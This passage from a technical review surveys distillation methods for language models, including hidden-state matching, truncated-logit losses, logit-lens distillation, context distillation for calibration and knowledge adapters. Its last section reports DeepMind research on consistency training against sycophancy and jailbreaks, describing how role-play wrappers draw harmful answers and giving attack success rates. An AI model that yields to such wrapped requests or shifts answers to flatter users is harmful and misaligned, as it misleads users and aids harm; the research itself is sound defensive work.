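ROUGE and BLEU score the student's text, not its agreement with the teacher. Dasgupta and Cohn also measured agreement directly for BERT, using held-out web text. Students trained with CKA had a lower KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities than students trained with a projection, at all four sizes plotted. The experiment had no control without a hidden-state loss, so it shows that CKA did better than a projection, but not that either method brought the outputs closer to the teacher's than output matching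 alone would have.

When the student and teacher have the same width, the developer can compare their hidden states directly. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* to demonstrate DMI-Lib, their software for recording activations while a model runs. Their teacher was the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, finetuned on half of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. The teacher scored 76.95% on the other half. They made students by copying 9, 18 or 24 of the teacher's layers and trained them on the same half as the teacher, using either a KL loss alone or a KL loss plus the squared error between length-normalised hidden states.

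| Student layers | Before training | Labels only | KL only | KL and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 26.02% | 29.53% | 33.75% | 36.18% |
| 18 | 26.46% | 42.99% | 52.15% | 55.14% |
| 24 | 41.80% | 57.20% | 62.79% | 64.75% |

Matching hidden states raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.0 percentage points, less than the 4.2 to 9.2 points gained by replacing labels with the teacher's probabilities. Yu and colleagues report one accuracy for each condition, with no spread over repeated runs, and the distillation was a short demonstration in a paper about software. A better-tuned KL baseline might have reduced the small gain from matching hidden states.

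### Equal compute and a tuned baseline

In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether the gain survives a stricter comparison. They gave each method the same amount of computation and tried the same learning rates, temperatures and loss weights for all of them. They first trained a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher with Google's Gemma 3 architecture on 106 billion tokens of web text. The students had 123 million and 735 million parameters, started from random weights, and trained on up to 108 billion and 168 billion tokens respectively.

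The output loss used the teacher's 128 largest logits at each position. The hidden-state loss compared the student's middle layer with the teacher's, through a learned map, after scaling both vectors to unit length. Without the scaling, a student with fewer layers could not reach the teacher's activation sizes. The mean squared magnitude at the teacher's middle layer was about 300,000, compared with about 100,000 in Google's pretrained model with the same shape as the smaller student.

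In the joint version, students trained on both losses throughout. In the sequential version, modelled on FitNets, they spent the first 1% to 5% of the compute matching hidden states alone and the rest matching outputs. The first phase runs only the lower half of the student and skips the unembedding, so it uses less compute per token than ordinary training (44% as much for the small student).

The table shows the best result for each method. Log-perplexity is the average cross-entropy on held-out text, so lower is better in every column.

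| Training | Log-perplexity, 123M | Log-perplexity, 735M | HellaSwag error, 123M | HellaSwag error, 735M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 3.063 | 2.639 | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Teacher's logits | 3.005 | 2.609 | 62.2% | 42.8% |
| Logits and hidden states, joint | 3.005 | 2.608 | 63.0% | 43.0% |
| Hidden states, then logits | 3.000 | 2.607 | 62.6% | 42.6% |

The joint version only matched logit distillation. The sequential version lowered perplexity by about half a percent for the small student and by less for the large one. The improvement appeared at every setting the team tried, but mostly where logit distillation had done badly, and it didn't carry over consistently to the downstream tests. The team could not do enough repeated runs to test significance. Guigon and colleagues suggest that the first phase gives the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually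 learn, which is similar to how Romero and colleagues explained the benefit of hints.

They think earlier studies found larger gains partly because authors tune a new method more carefully than its baseline, and often compare the two using equal numbers of training tokens rather than equal computation. Most of those studies also used encoder or encoder–decoder models, often trained for a single task. The students that Yu and colleagues cut from Qwen3-8B also differed from DeepMind's in that they began with the teacher's own layers, which may matter. Unlike a randomly initialised student's, their hidden states were already in the teacher's coordinates, so the hidden-state loss could help repair the damage from removing layers.

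### Hidden-state matching on its own

All of these students also trained on outputs, either alongside the hidden states or afterwards. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) apparently trained a student without using outputs. They mainly study distillation from a shortened list of the teacher's probabilities, and they ran feature matching, their name for training directly on hidden states, as a comparison.

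Qwen3-0.6B was trained on the outputs or hidden states of a larger teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, in three ways. The first used the teacher's 1,024 highest probabilities at each position. The second multiplied the teacher's stored final hidden states by its unembedding to rebuild the full logits, then trained the student on the KL divergence from those. The third, feature matching, trained the student's hidden state to predict the teacher's by mean squared error. The feature-matching loss fell from 14.2 to 0.75 over 500 training steps, but the student's perplexity on held-out text was 83,248, compared with 18.6 for the rebuilt logits and 18.3 for the top 1,024 probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size.

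| Teacher and student | Vocabulary size | Feature matching | Rebuilt logits | Top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 0.6B | 151,936 | 83,248 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3, 4B to 1.7B | 151,936 | 117,018 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 1B | 262,144 | 244,352 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B to 1B | 128,256 | 55,517 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B to 360M | 49,152 | 685 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

On four of the five pairs, feature matching left a student that predicted text little better than uniform guessing. These students must have been competent before the experiment, because training covered only about a million tokens, far too few to bring a randomly initialised network down to a perplexity of 18. Training on the hidden-state loss therefore damaged working models even as that loss steadily fell.

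The paper describes this version only as a regression on hidden states, and does not specify the student's layer or the projection between the two widths. It mentions no output loss, and the figures make a substantial one very unlikely. A perplexity of 83,248 is a cross-entropy of about 11.3. Even with a weight of 0.1, a cross-entropy term would have added about 1.1 to the training loss on similar text, which is more than the final total of 0.75.

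Without an output loss, this result is not surprising. The projection is used only during training. When the student generates text, it applies its own unembedding to the unprojected hidden state, and the squared error does not depend on the resulting probabilities. Training could therefore move the hidden states to places where the student's unembedding produces nonsense, as long as the projection could still map them close to the teacher's.

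A fairer test of the features would apply the teacher's unembedding to the projected vectors. Khanbayov and Kurban do not report one, so their result does not show whether the student had learned enough about the teacher's states to predict text. The target did contain enough information, because the version with rebuilt logits also used the teacher's final hidden state, 2,048 numbers per position, and trained as well as a student with the live teacher (18.615 against 18.618). Matching the hidden states directly gave a different result because it measured the error before the teacher's unembedding instead of after it.

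This also explains the conflict with the positive studies. In those studies, an output loss kept the student's probabilities usable, and the hidden-state loss could only add to what the output loss achieved. DeepMind's sequential students first trained on hidden states alone, but more than 90% of their compute then went into training on outputs.

### What a shortened list of probabilities leaves out

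Output matching can fail in a similar way when the developer saves storage by keeping only the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens. Developers usually rescale both models' probabilities so that those of the kept tokens sum to one, then compute the KL divergence over these tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this loss depends only on differences between the kept tokens' logits. Adding the same constant to all of these logits therefore leaves the loss unchanged but changes the probability of every token that was not kept.

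Suppose the teacher gives its four kept tokens a total probability of 0.8, and the student matches the teacher exactly. Lowering the student's four kept logits by $\ln 6$ raises the total probability of all other tokens from 0.2 to 0.6. The rescaled loss stays at zero, but the full KL divergence rises from zero to 0.335. A low rescaled loss therefore doesn't limit the student's behaviour in the way a low full KL divergence does.

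In a trained model, the effect was smaller but measurable. With Llama-3.1-8B as teacher, Llama-3.2-1B as student and $k=256$, the teacher gave the other tokens a probability of 0.022 on average. The student gave them 0.078 after training on the shortened list and 0.047 after training on the full distribution. Adding ordinary next-token prediction to the shortened-list training lowered the student's figure to 0.054.

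The gap was much larger when a Qwen3 student trained on text it had generated. At positions where the teacher was more uncertain than usual, the KL divergence was 4.03 with the top 100 tokens and 0.59 with the full vocabulary. At the other positions, the figures were 0.45 and 0.42.

The $k$ kept probabilities give $k-1$ equations for the $d$ numbers in the teacher's final hidden state, so they cannot determine the full distribution unless $k$ is at least $d+1$. For a model as wide as Qwen2.5-7B, $k$ must be at least 3,585. Khanbayov and Kurban list published experiments that kept between 10 and 128 probabilities. Storing the hidden state takes less space than storing $d+1$ probabilities, and a developer who has the teacher's unembedding can recover all the logits from it.

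### Comparing layers by the tokens they predict

Squared error ignores the unembedding, but a developer can account for it by applying the unembedding at every layer. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the logit lens, which computes token probabilities from a middle layer's hidden state as though that layer were the last. The teacher and student each use their own unembedding. The two distributions cover the same vocabulary, so the models can have different widths and need no projection.

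The loss on each pair of layers is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's. KL divergence mainly penalises either too little or too much probability, depending on its direction. The Jensen–Shannon divergence penalises both, and Dhakal and colleagues argue that this matters more in middle layers, where unlikely tokens may still contribute to the final prediction.

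They first observed that a GPT-2 student trained on outputs came close to its teacher at the last layer but diverged from it at earlier layers. To correct this, they added the lens loss on five middle layers to an output loss and trained on 15,000 instructions with responses. The scores below are average ROUGE-L scores over five instruction-following tests. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words a response shares with a reference answer.

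| Student | Output loss only | Squared error on hidden states | Lens loss | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120M | 17.56 | 20.38 | 21.12 | 23.52 |
| GPT-2, 340M | 21.02 | 21.26 | 23.72 | 23.52 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 24.00 | not tested | 25.48 | 26.56 |

Squared error achieved about four fifths of the lens loss's improvement for the smaller GPT-2 student, but less than a tenth for the larger one. The smaller student's gap of 0.74 points is hard to interpret, because its score varied by more than that with the number of layers matched: 20.62 with one layer, 20.00 with three, 21.12 with five and 20.60 with six. The larger student's gap of 2.46 points is better evidence for the lens. Training with the lens loss takes more compute, since every matched layer requires another multiplication by the whole unembedding, and matching six layers did not fit in the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics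 processor.

At a middle layer, the lens only approximates the rest of the network. The model never applies its unembedding there, and later layers can use directions that barely affect the unembedding's output, such as those that help create attention sinks. A low lens loss at layer 10 therefore doesn't guarantee that layers 11 onwards receive equivalent input. The loss on the final outputs again has to correct the differences that the lens loss misses.

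### Transferring robustness and safety

Compression studies mostly measure whether a student keeps its teacher's accuracy. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026) instead try to transfer a particular behaviour, such as robustness or safety, to a student that already performs its own task well. They hypothesise that such behaviours depend partly on the geometry of a model's hidden states, meaning how the states for different inputs lie relative to one another. They train the student to match the geometry of a teacher that has the desired behaviour, without copying the teacher's activations or predictions. A second loss preserves the student's performance on its original task. The teacher can have a different task and different training data.

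The image experiments used a teacher that coped well with corrupted pictures and a student that was accurate only on clean ones. The aim was to make the student more robust without collecting new data. Three measurable properties of the teacher's representations, related to the task and to the desired behaviour, explained up to 85% of the variance in how well robustness transferred. A developer could use them to choose a teacher before training.

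Pogoncheff and Beyeler combined the method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and report safer behaviour in small language models. DPO acts on output probabilities, so these experiments test the method as a supplement to output training. If it works reliably, a well-behaved small model could serve as the teacher for larger ones, as Pogoncheff and Beyeler propose.

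## Copying the effect of a prompt into the weights

A developer may also want a model to copy its own behaviour under a different prompt. If a few solved examples precede a question, a language model often picks up the task from them, which researchers call in-context learning. The examples take up space in the prompt and make every query more expensive, so it would be cheaper if the model behaved the same way without them. The reference is then the model with the examples in its prompt, and the trained model starts as the same network without them. The two have the same width and the same unembedding, so the developer can compare their activations directly, with no projection or CKA. (With a clean prompt as the reference, the same set-up can train a model to ignore a misleading cue.)

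The usual method, context distillation, matches outputs. The reference model is given extra context followed by a text. The trained model is given only the text and learns to assign the text's tokens the same probabilities as the reference model does. Early versions used one fixed context, such as a constitution or a persona, according to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026). Later versions also taught models to reproduce the effect of their own written reasoning.

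Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, argue that a model can learn to reproduce a prompted model's answers without working the same way internally. If so, activation matching might preserve subtle features of behaviour that training on answers misses. They measure one such feature, calibration.

### Calibration as a test of subtle behaviour

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compute

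$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| ,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 45 of the first group and 24 of the second right, so its calibration error is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.09. A second model that gave the same answers, each with a confidence of 0.99, would have the same accuracy of 69% but a calibration error of 0.30.

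Finetuning on answers tends to produce the second kind of model. Guo and colleagues explain that after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the cross-entropy by raising the network's confidence. A language model can reach that point quickly with only four or eight training examples.

Calibration depends only on a model's output probabilities and on which answers are right. A copy with zero KL divergence from the prompted model therefore has the same calibration error, even if its activations differ. Training on the prompted model's full output probabilities, often called soft outputs or soft labels, keeps the information that training on single answers discards. The decisive comparison is therefore between activation matching and training on soft outputs.

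### How IA2 works

Some researchers have claimed that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent inside the network. If so, finetuning a model on a few examples should produce activations similar to those of the original model with the same examples in its prompt. Mishra and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 16 to 36 layers, using 100 test questions per dataset. They computed the cosine similarity between the two models' attention outputs at the answer's token positions. The activations aligned better near the first and last layers but were clearly misaligned in the middle ones.

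Different activations don't prove different behaviour, since a rotated model has the same outputs as the original. In these experiments the behaviour differed too, because the finetuned models were much less well calibrated. Mishra and colleagues therefore designed IA2, short for "ICL Activation Alignment" (ICL is in-context learning), to bring the activations together. With $N$ labelled examples, it works as follows:

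1. Take one example as the query and place the other $N-1$, with their answers, before it in random order.
2. Let the model generate an answer, and record the output of the attention block in every layer at every answer position.
3. Give the model the same query and the same generated answer without the examples. Train it to reduce the squared distance between its attention outputs and the recorded ones.
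4. Once the error on held-out examples stops falling, finetune the model on the true answers with cross-entropy.

Training changes only a rank-8 LoRA correction to the attention matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_O$, the first two of which determine the attention weights. The feed-forward blocks and the unembedding stay frozen, so zero error in step 3 would give the copy exactly the prompted model's next-token probabilities at each answer position. Both models start from the same token embedding at that position. If the first attention block adds the same vector in both models, the feed-forward block receives the same input and also adds the same vector. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the unembedding also receives the same input in both models.

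In practice the error can't reach zero. For one attention head, the prompted model's output at position $t$ is

$$W_O\sum_{s\in\text{examples}}A_{t,s}W_Vh_s+W_O\sum_{s\in\text{query, answer}}A_{t,s}W_Vh_s .$$

The copy has no examples to attend to, so it must reconstruct the first sum from the query and the answer so far, using one small weight change for all queries. Its accuracy depends heavily on which matrices can change. When Mishra and colleagues let only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ change, the full method's accuracy on film-review sentiment with Llama-3.2-1B fell from 90.4% to 65.7%. Adding $W_V$ to these two, instead of $W_O$, gave 88.7%, and raising the rank to 16 gave no improvement.

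The prompted model sometimes answers wrongly, and step 3 copies those mistakes too. Step 4 uses the true answers, which can correct them.

### Accuracy and calibration on the 12 benchmarks

Mishra and colleagues trained more than 13,000 models for *IA2*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used 12 benchmarks, some of them only to test models on data unlike the training examples. Eight benchmarks require a one-token answer: three on sentiment, two on news topics, two on multiple-choice science and one with true-or-false questions. The other four, three in mathematics and one in science, require longer answers. The results for each method use the best of three learning rates and are averaged over five sets of examples.

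They measured calibration only on the one-token tasks. The table averages their published results over 11 pairs of training and test sets for Qwen3-4B, with four examples, and over 10 pairs for Llama 3.2, with eight examples.

| Method | Accuracy, Qwen | Calibration error, Qwen | Accuracy, Llama | Calibration error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 59.3% | 0.12 | 52.2% | 0.11 |
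| Finetuning on answers | 58.5% | 0.31 | 53.4% | 0.31 |
| Activation matching only | 61.3% | 0.18 | 50.2% | 0.19 |
| Activation matching, then answers | 67.7% | 0.22 | 66.7% | 0.23 |

Matching activations before finetuning on answers raised accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points and reduced calibration error by about a quarter, compared with finetuning on answers alone. In paired tests across all one-token tasks, the accuracy gain was statistically significant at every number of examples from 2 to 128. The calibration gain was significant except at 16 and 32 examples.

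Activation matching alone appears better calibrated than the full sequence because of two news-topic tests. On these tests, the Qwen model's accuracy after activation matching was about 24% with four possible topics, which is no better than guessing. A model that guesses among four topics with a confidence of 0.25 has a calibration error near zero, even though its answers are useless. Without the news tests, the average calibration errors are nearly equal. For Qwen, they are 0.19 with activation matching alone and 0.18 with the full sequence, and for Llama they are 0.21 and 0.18.

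Neither version fully reproduced the prompted model's calibration. On film reviews, the activation-matched Qwen model was nearly as accurate as the prompted model (82.7% against 85.4%), but its calibration error was more than twice as large (0.28 against 0.13). If activation matching mainly preserved subtle features, we would expect it to preserve calibration at least as well as accuracy.

Two models with similar average scores may also disagree on individual questions, and models with very different accuracy must disagree on some. With film-review examples in its prompt, the Qwen model classified 41.9% of financial news sentences correctly. The copy that had learned from the same kind of examples classified 71.3% correctly. It was more useful here but not a faithful copy, since the two must have disagreed on at least 29% of the sentences on average.

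In another test, the examples were science questions with four choices, while the test questions had eight. As the number of examples grew, the prompted model became less accurate, and so did the model trained only to match its activations. Models trained on the correct answers as well as the activations did not show this decline.

A faithful copy of a prompted model also inherits any miscalibration in that model. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that in-context examples did not consistently improve the calibration of Flan-T5 on seven classification datasets. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) describes a trade-off between accuracy and calibration in prompted models, which standard rescaling of the logits does not easily remove.

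Mishra and colleagues also found that, across training runs, models whose activations were more similar to the prompted model's had lower calibration error. The runs used different training methods, so this correlation doesn't prove that the similarity caused the better calibration.

The LoRA corrections from the full sequence and from activation matching alone shared about 39% of the directions they spanned, while those from finetuning on answers were almost orthogonal to both. The paper concludes that finetuning on answers practically can't reach the weights that activation matching finds, but these overlaps are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Two unrelated eight-dimensional subspaces of a 2,000-dimensional space overlap by only 0.4% on average, so unrelated corrections would also be almost orthogonal. The 39% overlap is unsurprising too, because the full sequence starts its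 second stage from the activation-matched weights.

### What the answer stage supplies

On longer answers, the value of the second stage varied widely. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-4B with four examples:

| Task | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Finetuning on answers | Activation matching only | Activation matching, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 56.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
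| The same, with altered numbers and names | 45.4% | 68.4% | 64.5% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| Harder algebra | 21.0% | 60.4% | 50.4% | 47.8% | 55.3% |
| Science | 15.4% | 37.5% | 35.0% | 6.9% | 40.8% |

On the science questions, activation matching alone left the model worse than before training. The five runs averaged 6.9% with a standard deviation of 13.8, which would fit four runs at 0% and one at about 34.5%. The smallest Llama model also failed, scoring 0.0% after activation matching and 12.0% after both stages.

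An answer counts as correct only if it also follows the required format, so a few wrong tokens at the end can make an otherwise correct answer count as wrong. The matching error gives those tokens no more weight than any others. This may explain the failures, although Mishra and colleagues don't analyse them.

The second stage could help by correcting errors that matter to the output or by adding information from the true answers that the prompted model lacked. Mishra and colleagues ran a version that separates these two possibilities. Its second stage used the prompted model's own answers instead of the true ones, so it couldn't add information that the model lacked.

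| Accuracy after each kind of training | Science, Qwen3-4B | Film reviews, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching only | 6.9% | 64.9% |
| Then the prompted model's own answers | 32.8% | 64.7% |
| Then the true answers instead | 40.8% | 90.4% |
| True answers, no activation matching | 35.0% | 53.5% |
| Prompted model | 37.5% | 77.0% |

On the science questions, training on outputs produced most of the recovery, even without any new information. The activation-matched model had not learned to write what its reference wrote, and output training largely corrected this. On film reviews, training on the model's own answers gave no improvement, while training on the true labels raised accuracy by 26 points, to well above the reference's level. That gain made the model a better classifier, but it isn't evidence that the model copied the reference more closely.

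The first stage also mattered, since training on true answers alone reached only 53.5% on film reviews. Activation matching seems to have prepared the model to learn the task from just eight labels. Romero and colleagues explained hints in image classifiers similarly.

School mathematics was an exception, because training on the true solutions after activation matching lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 73.6%. Training on the activations and the model's own answers at the same time gave 77.0% accuracy. Mishra and colleagues suspect that a model's own answers are sometimes easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would naturally write.

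### Activation matching against soft outputs

One study compared activation matching with soft outputs on two tasks, using Llama models of about one billion parameters. Every method used the prompted model's own answers as training data.

| Method | School mathematics, accuracy | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 34.6% | 77.0% | 0.10 |
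| Generated answers only | 28.2% | 52.3% | 0.38 |
| Soft outputs | 36.1% | 55.9% | 0.16 |
| Activation matching only | 29.3% | 64.9% | 0.30 |
| Activation matching, then answers | 30.3% | 64.7% | 0.33 |
| Activation matching and answers together | 37.0% | 66.9% | 0.28 |

In mathematics, soft outputs were clearly better than activation matching alone and within a point of the joint method. Mishra and colleagues also tuned the joint method more, choosing the best of four loss weights at each of the three learning rates.

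On film reviews, the models trained to match soft outputs came closest to the prompted model's calibration, with about half the calibration error of any activation-matched models. But they were 55.9% accurate on a task with two possible answers, so their calibration error may be low only because they guessed cautiously. The activation-matched models were 9 to 11 points more accurate on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 15 to 19 points. With that much variation, five runs are too few to establish the difference.

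The result counts against the claim that activations are needed to copy calibration, but one small model on one task can't settle it. Activation matching followed by training on true labels did much better on the same task, with an accuracy of 90.4% and a calibration error of 0.09, but the soft-output model was never trained on those labels. A fair comparison would train a model on soft outputs and then on the true labels, which none of the reported runs did.

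### Storing a document in an adapter

A prompt can also supply facts. In *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025) store each document in its own adapter, a rank-16 LoRA correction that a developer can attach to a frozen model or remove from it. The model first generates summaries of a passage, or questions and answers about it. The reference then receives the passage followed by this generated text, while the trained model receives only the generated text.

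Deep context distillation matches hidden states and token probabilities at the same time. On the generated text, the loss is

$$L=\text{KL}\bigl(p^{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,p^{\theta}\bigr)+\sum_{\ell}\frac{\lVert h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell}-h^{\theta}_{\ell}\rVert_1}{\lVert h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell}\rVert_1} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Each term in the sum is a relative error, so layers with large activations don't dominate.

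On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories and scripts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.5 ROUGE-L without the document. The best adapter raised this to 27.3, and putting the document in the prompt raised it to 38.0, so the adapter recovered nearly three fifths of the prompt's effect. An adapter trained by next-token prediction on the document reached only 17.9. Part of the gap between the two adapters comes from the generated text, because deep context distillation on the original document scored 24.5.

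Caccia and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effects of the two losses. They trained adapters for Phi-3, a model with about three billion parameters, on 140 NarrativeQA documents. They tested each version alone and with a second adapter that had learned to answer questions from other documents.

| Loss | ROUGE-L, document adapter alone | ROUGE-L, with question-answering adapter |
|---|---|---|
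| Hidden states and probabilities | 23.1 | 32.3 |
| Probabilities only | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| Hidden states only | 18.8 | 29.5 |

Training on probabilities alone worked better than training on hidden states alone. Adding hidden states to the probabilities improved the score by 1.4 points without the question-answering adapter, but did not improve it with the adapter. The test set had only 20 documents, so the 1.4-point gain may be noise. Caccia and colleagues did not measure calibration, so it is unclear whether the hidden states preserved something that ROUGE-L misses.

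*Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026), a study of compression, reports the same order. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%, a student scored about 28% after training on hidden states alone, 59.9% after training on the teacher's probabilities, and 60.6% after training on both.

Training on hidden states alone did far less damage in the document adapters than in Khanbayov and Kurban's students, which could barely predict text. Those students learned from larger models with different coordinates, whereas Phi-3 was learning from itself, so its hidden states started in the right coordinates. Phi-3 scored 12.1 on the full test set without an adapter and 18.8 with the one trained on hidden states alone, which suggests that the adapter had stored something useful.

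## Training a model to ignore misleading cues

Chatbots often answer a plain question correctly but change their answer when the user hints at another one. This tendency to agree with a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play, to get an answer from a model that would refuse the bare request. In both cases the model behaves well on the clean prompt, which contains only the request, and badly on the wrapped prompt, which adds a cue. Its behaviour on the clean prompt can therefore serve as the training target for the wrapped one.

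*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two ways to train a model to ignore misleading cues. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method by James Chua and colleagues, matches outputs. The original model answers a clean prompt, and finetuning with cross-entropy teaches it to give the same answer when the prompt is wrapped in a misleading cue. Activation consistency training (ACT), which the paper introduces, brings the model's activations on the wrapped prompt closer to those on the clean prompt. It uses the prompts alone, without a target answer.

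### Simulating zero error over the prompt

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues simulated a perfect result with activation patching, which records activations in one run of a model and writes them over the activations in another. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They recorded the residual stream on the clean prompt and copied it into the run on the wrapped prompt, at every layer and every prompt position. Padding on the left made the two prompts equally long. They didn't patch the response. (A figure caption in the paper describes patching only the tokens that both prompts end with, but the account of this test says all positions.)

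The model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time without patching and 86% with it. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%, so Irpan and colleagues decided to match all layers in training.

They give two possible reasons for the remaining 14%. The model may get the question wrong even without the cue, or the response tokens may still attend to the cue, since patching stops where the response begins. A rough calculation suggests that the first reason explains most of it. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of the clean questions correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested option about 13% of the time even with no cue. A model that answered exactly as it does on clean questions would then score about 87%.

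The second reason probably matters more when only layer 20 is patched. If the patch covers every prompt position, the first response token still has the clean prompt's probabilities, but later response tokens still attend to the cue in the lower layers. If the model writes some text before choosing an option, the cue can influence the choice.

### The ACT loss and the positions it leaves out

ACT trains the model to produce the patched activations itself. Its loss is

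$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal L|\,|\mathcal T|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\left\lVert h^{\theta}_{\ell,t}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-\text{sg}\!\left(h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell,t}(p_{\text{clean}})\right)\right\rVert^{2},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the set of all layers, $\mathcal T$ is a set of matching token positions, and the reference is the model before training. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the clean activations as constants. Without a fixed target, training could lower the loss by making the clean activations more like the wrapped ones, which would spread the bad behaviour to clean prompts.

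When Irpan and colleagues included all token positions in $\mathcal T$, training diverged. They don't explain why, but the cue's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so they have no sensible target. Training became more stable when they restricted $\mathcal T$ to the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. If a user states a preference for answer A before asking a question, this shared suffix contains the whole question. If the preference comes after the question, the suffix may contain only the markers that end the user's turn. Irpan and colleagues note that the restriction makes ACT less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end.

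If the error on the suffix were zero, the first response token would have the same probabilities as on the clean prompt, because the researchers trained only the attention weights. Even so, this would guarantee very little about the rest of the response, since every later token could still attend to the cue, whose activations the loss doesn't cover.

After ACT, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 64.0% of the time. The improvement was about two fifths of that from patching all layers, and the score was close to the result of patching layer 20 alone. Patching covered more positions and left no error at any of them. ACT also had to generalise, because its training questions came from datasets other than MMLU. Training only the upper half of the layers gave 60.0%.

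### Similar results on sycophancy

The main sycophancy experiment covered four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was one of Google's frontier models at the time and had its reasoning mode turned off. For each method, Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and chose the run that best balanced avoiding sycophancy with answering clean questions correctly. The table gives both measures on MMLU.

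| Model | Avoids sycophancy: untrained | ACT | BCT | Clean accuracy: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

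ACT and BCT never differ by more than 2.5 points in avoiding sycophancy, and neither is consistently ahead. The confidence intervals, about one point either way, reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs, so the small differences in the table may not replicate. On Gemini, ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the intervals, and clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Neither method came close to perfect consistency. The calculation that gave a ceiling of 87% for Gemma 2 2B gives about 97% for Gemini.

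Both methods take their targets from the model they are training. To see whether this matters, Irpan and colleagues also finetuned Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Gemini's clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and the model became more sycophantic. ACT avoids the problem of outdated answers because it doesn't train on answers.

### BCT's advantage on jailbreaks

For the jailbreak experiment, the researchers kept only training examples in which the model refused the clean request but answered it when it was wrapped in a jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They tested on two other collections of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, using some kinds of jailbreak that appeared in training and some that did not. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

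| Model | ClearHarm: untrained | ACT | BCT | WildguardTest: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 39.2% | 21.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 44.4% | 24.6% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 51.4% | 43.2% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 55.5% | 38.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% |

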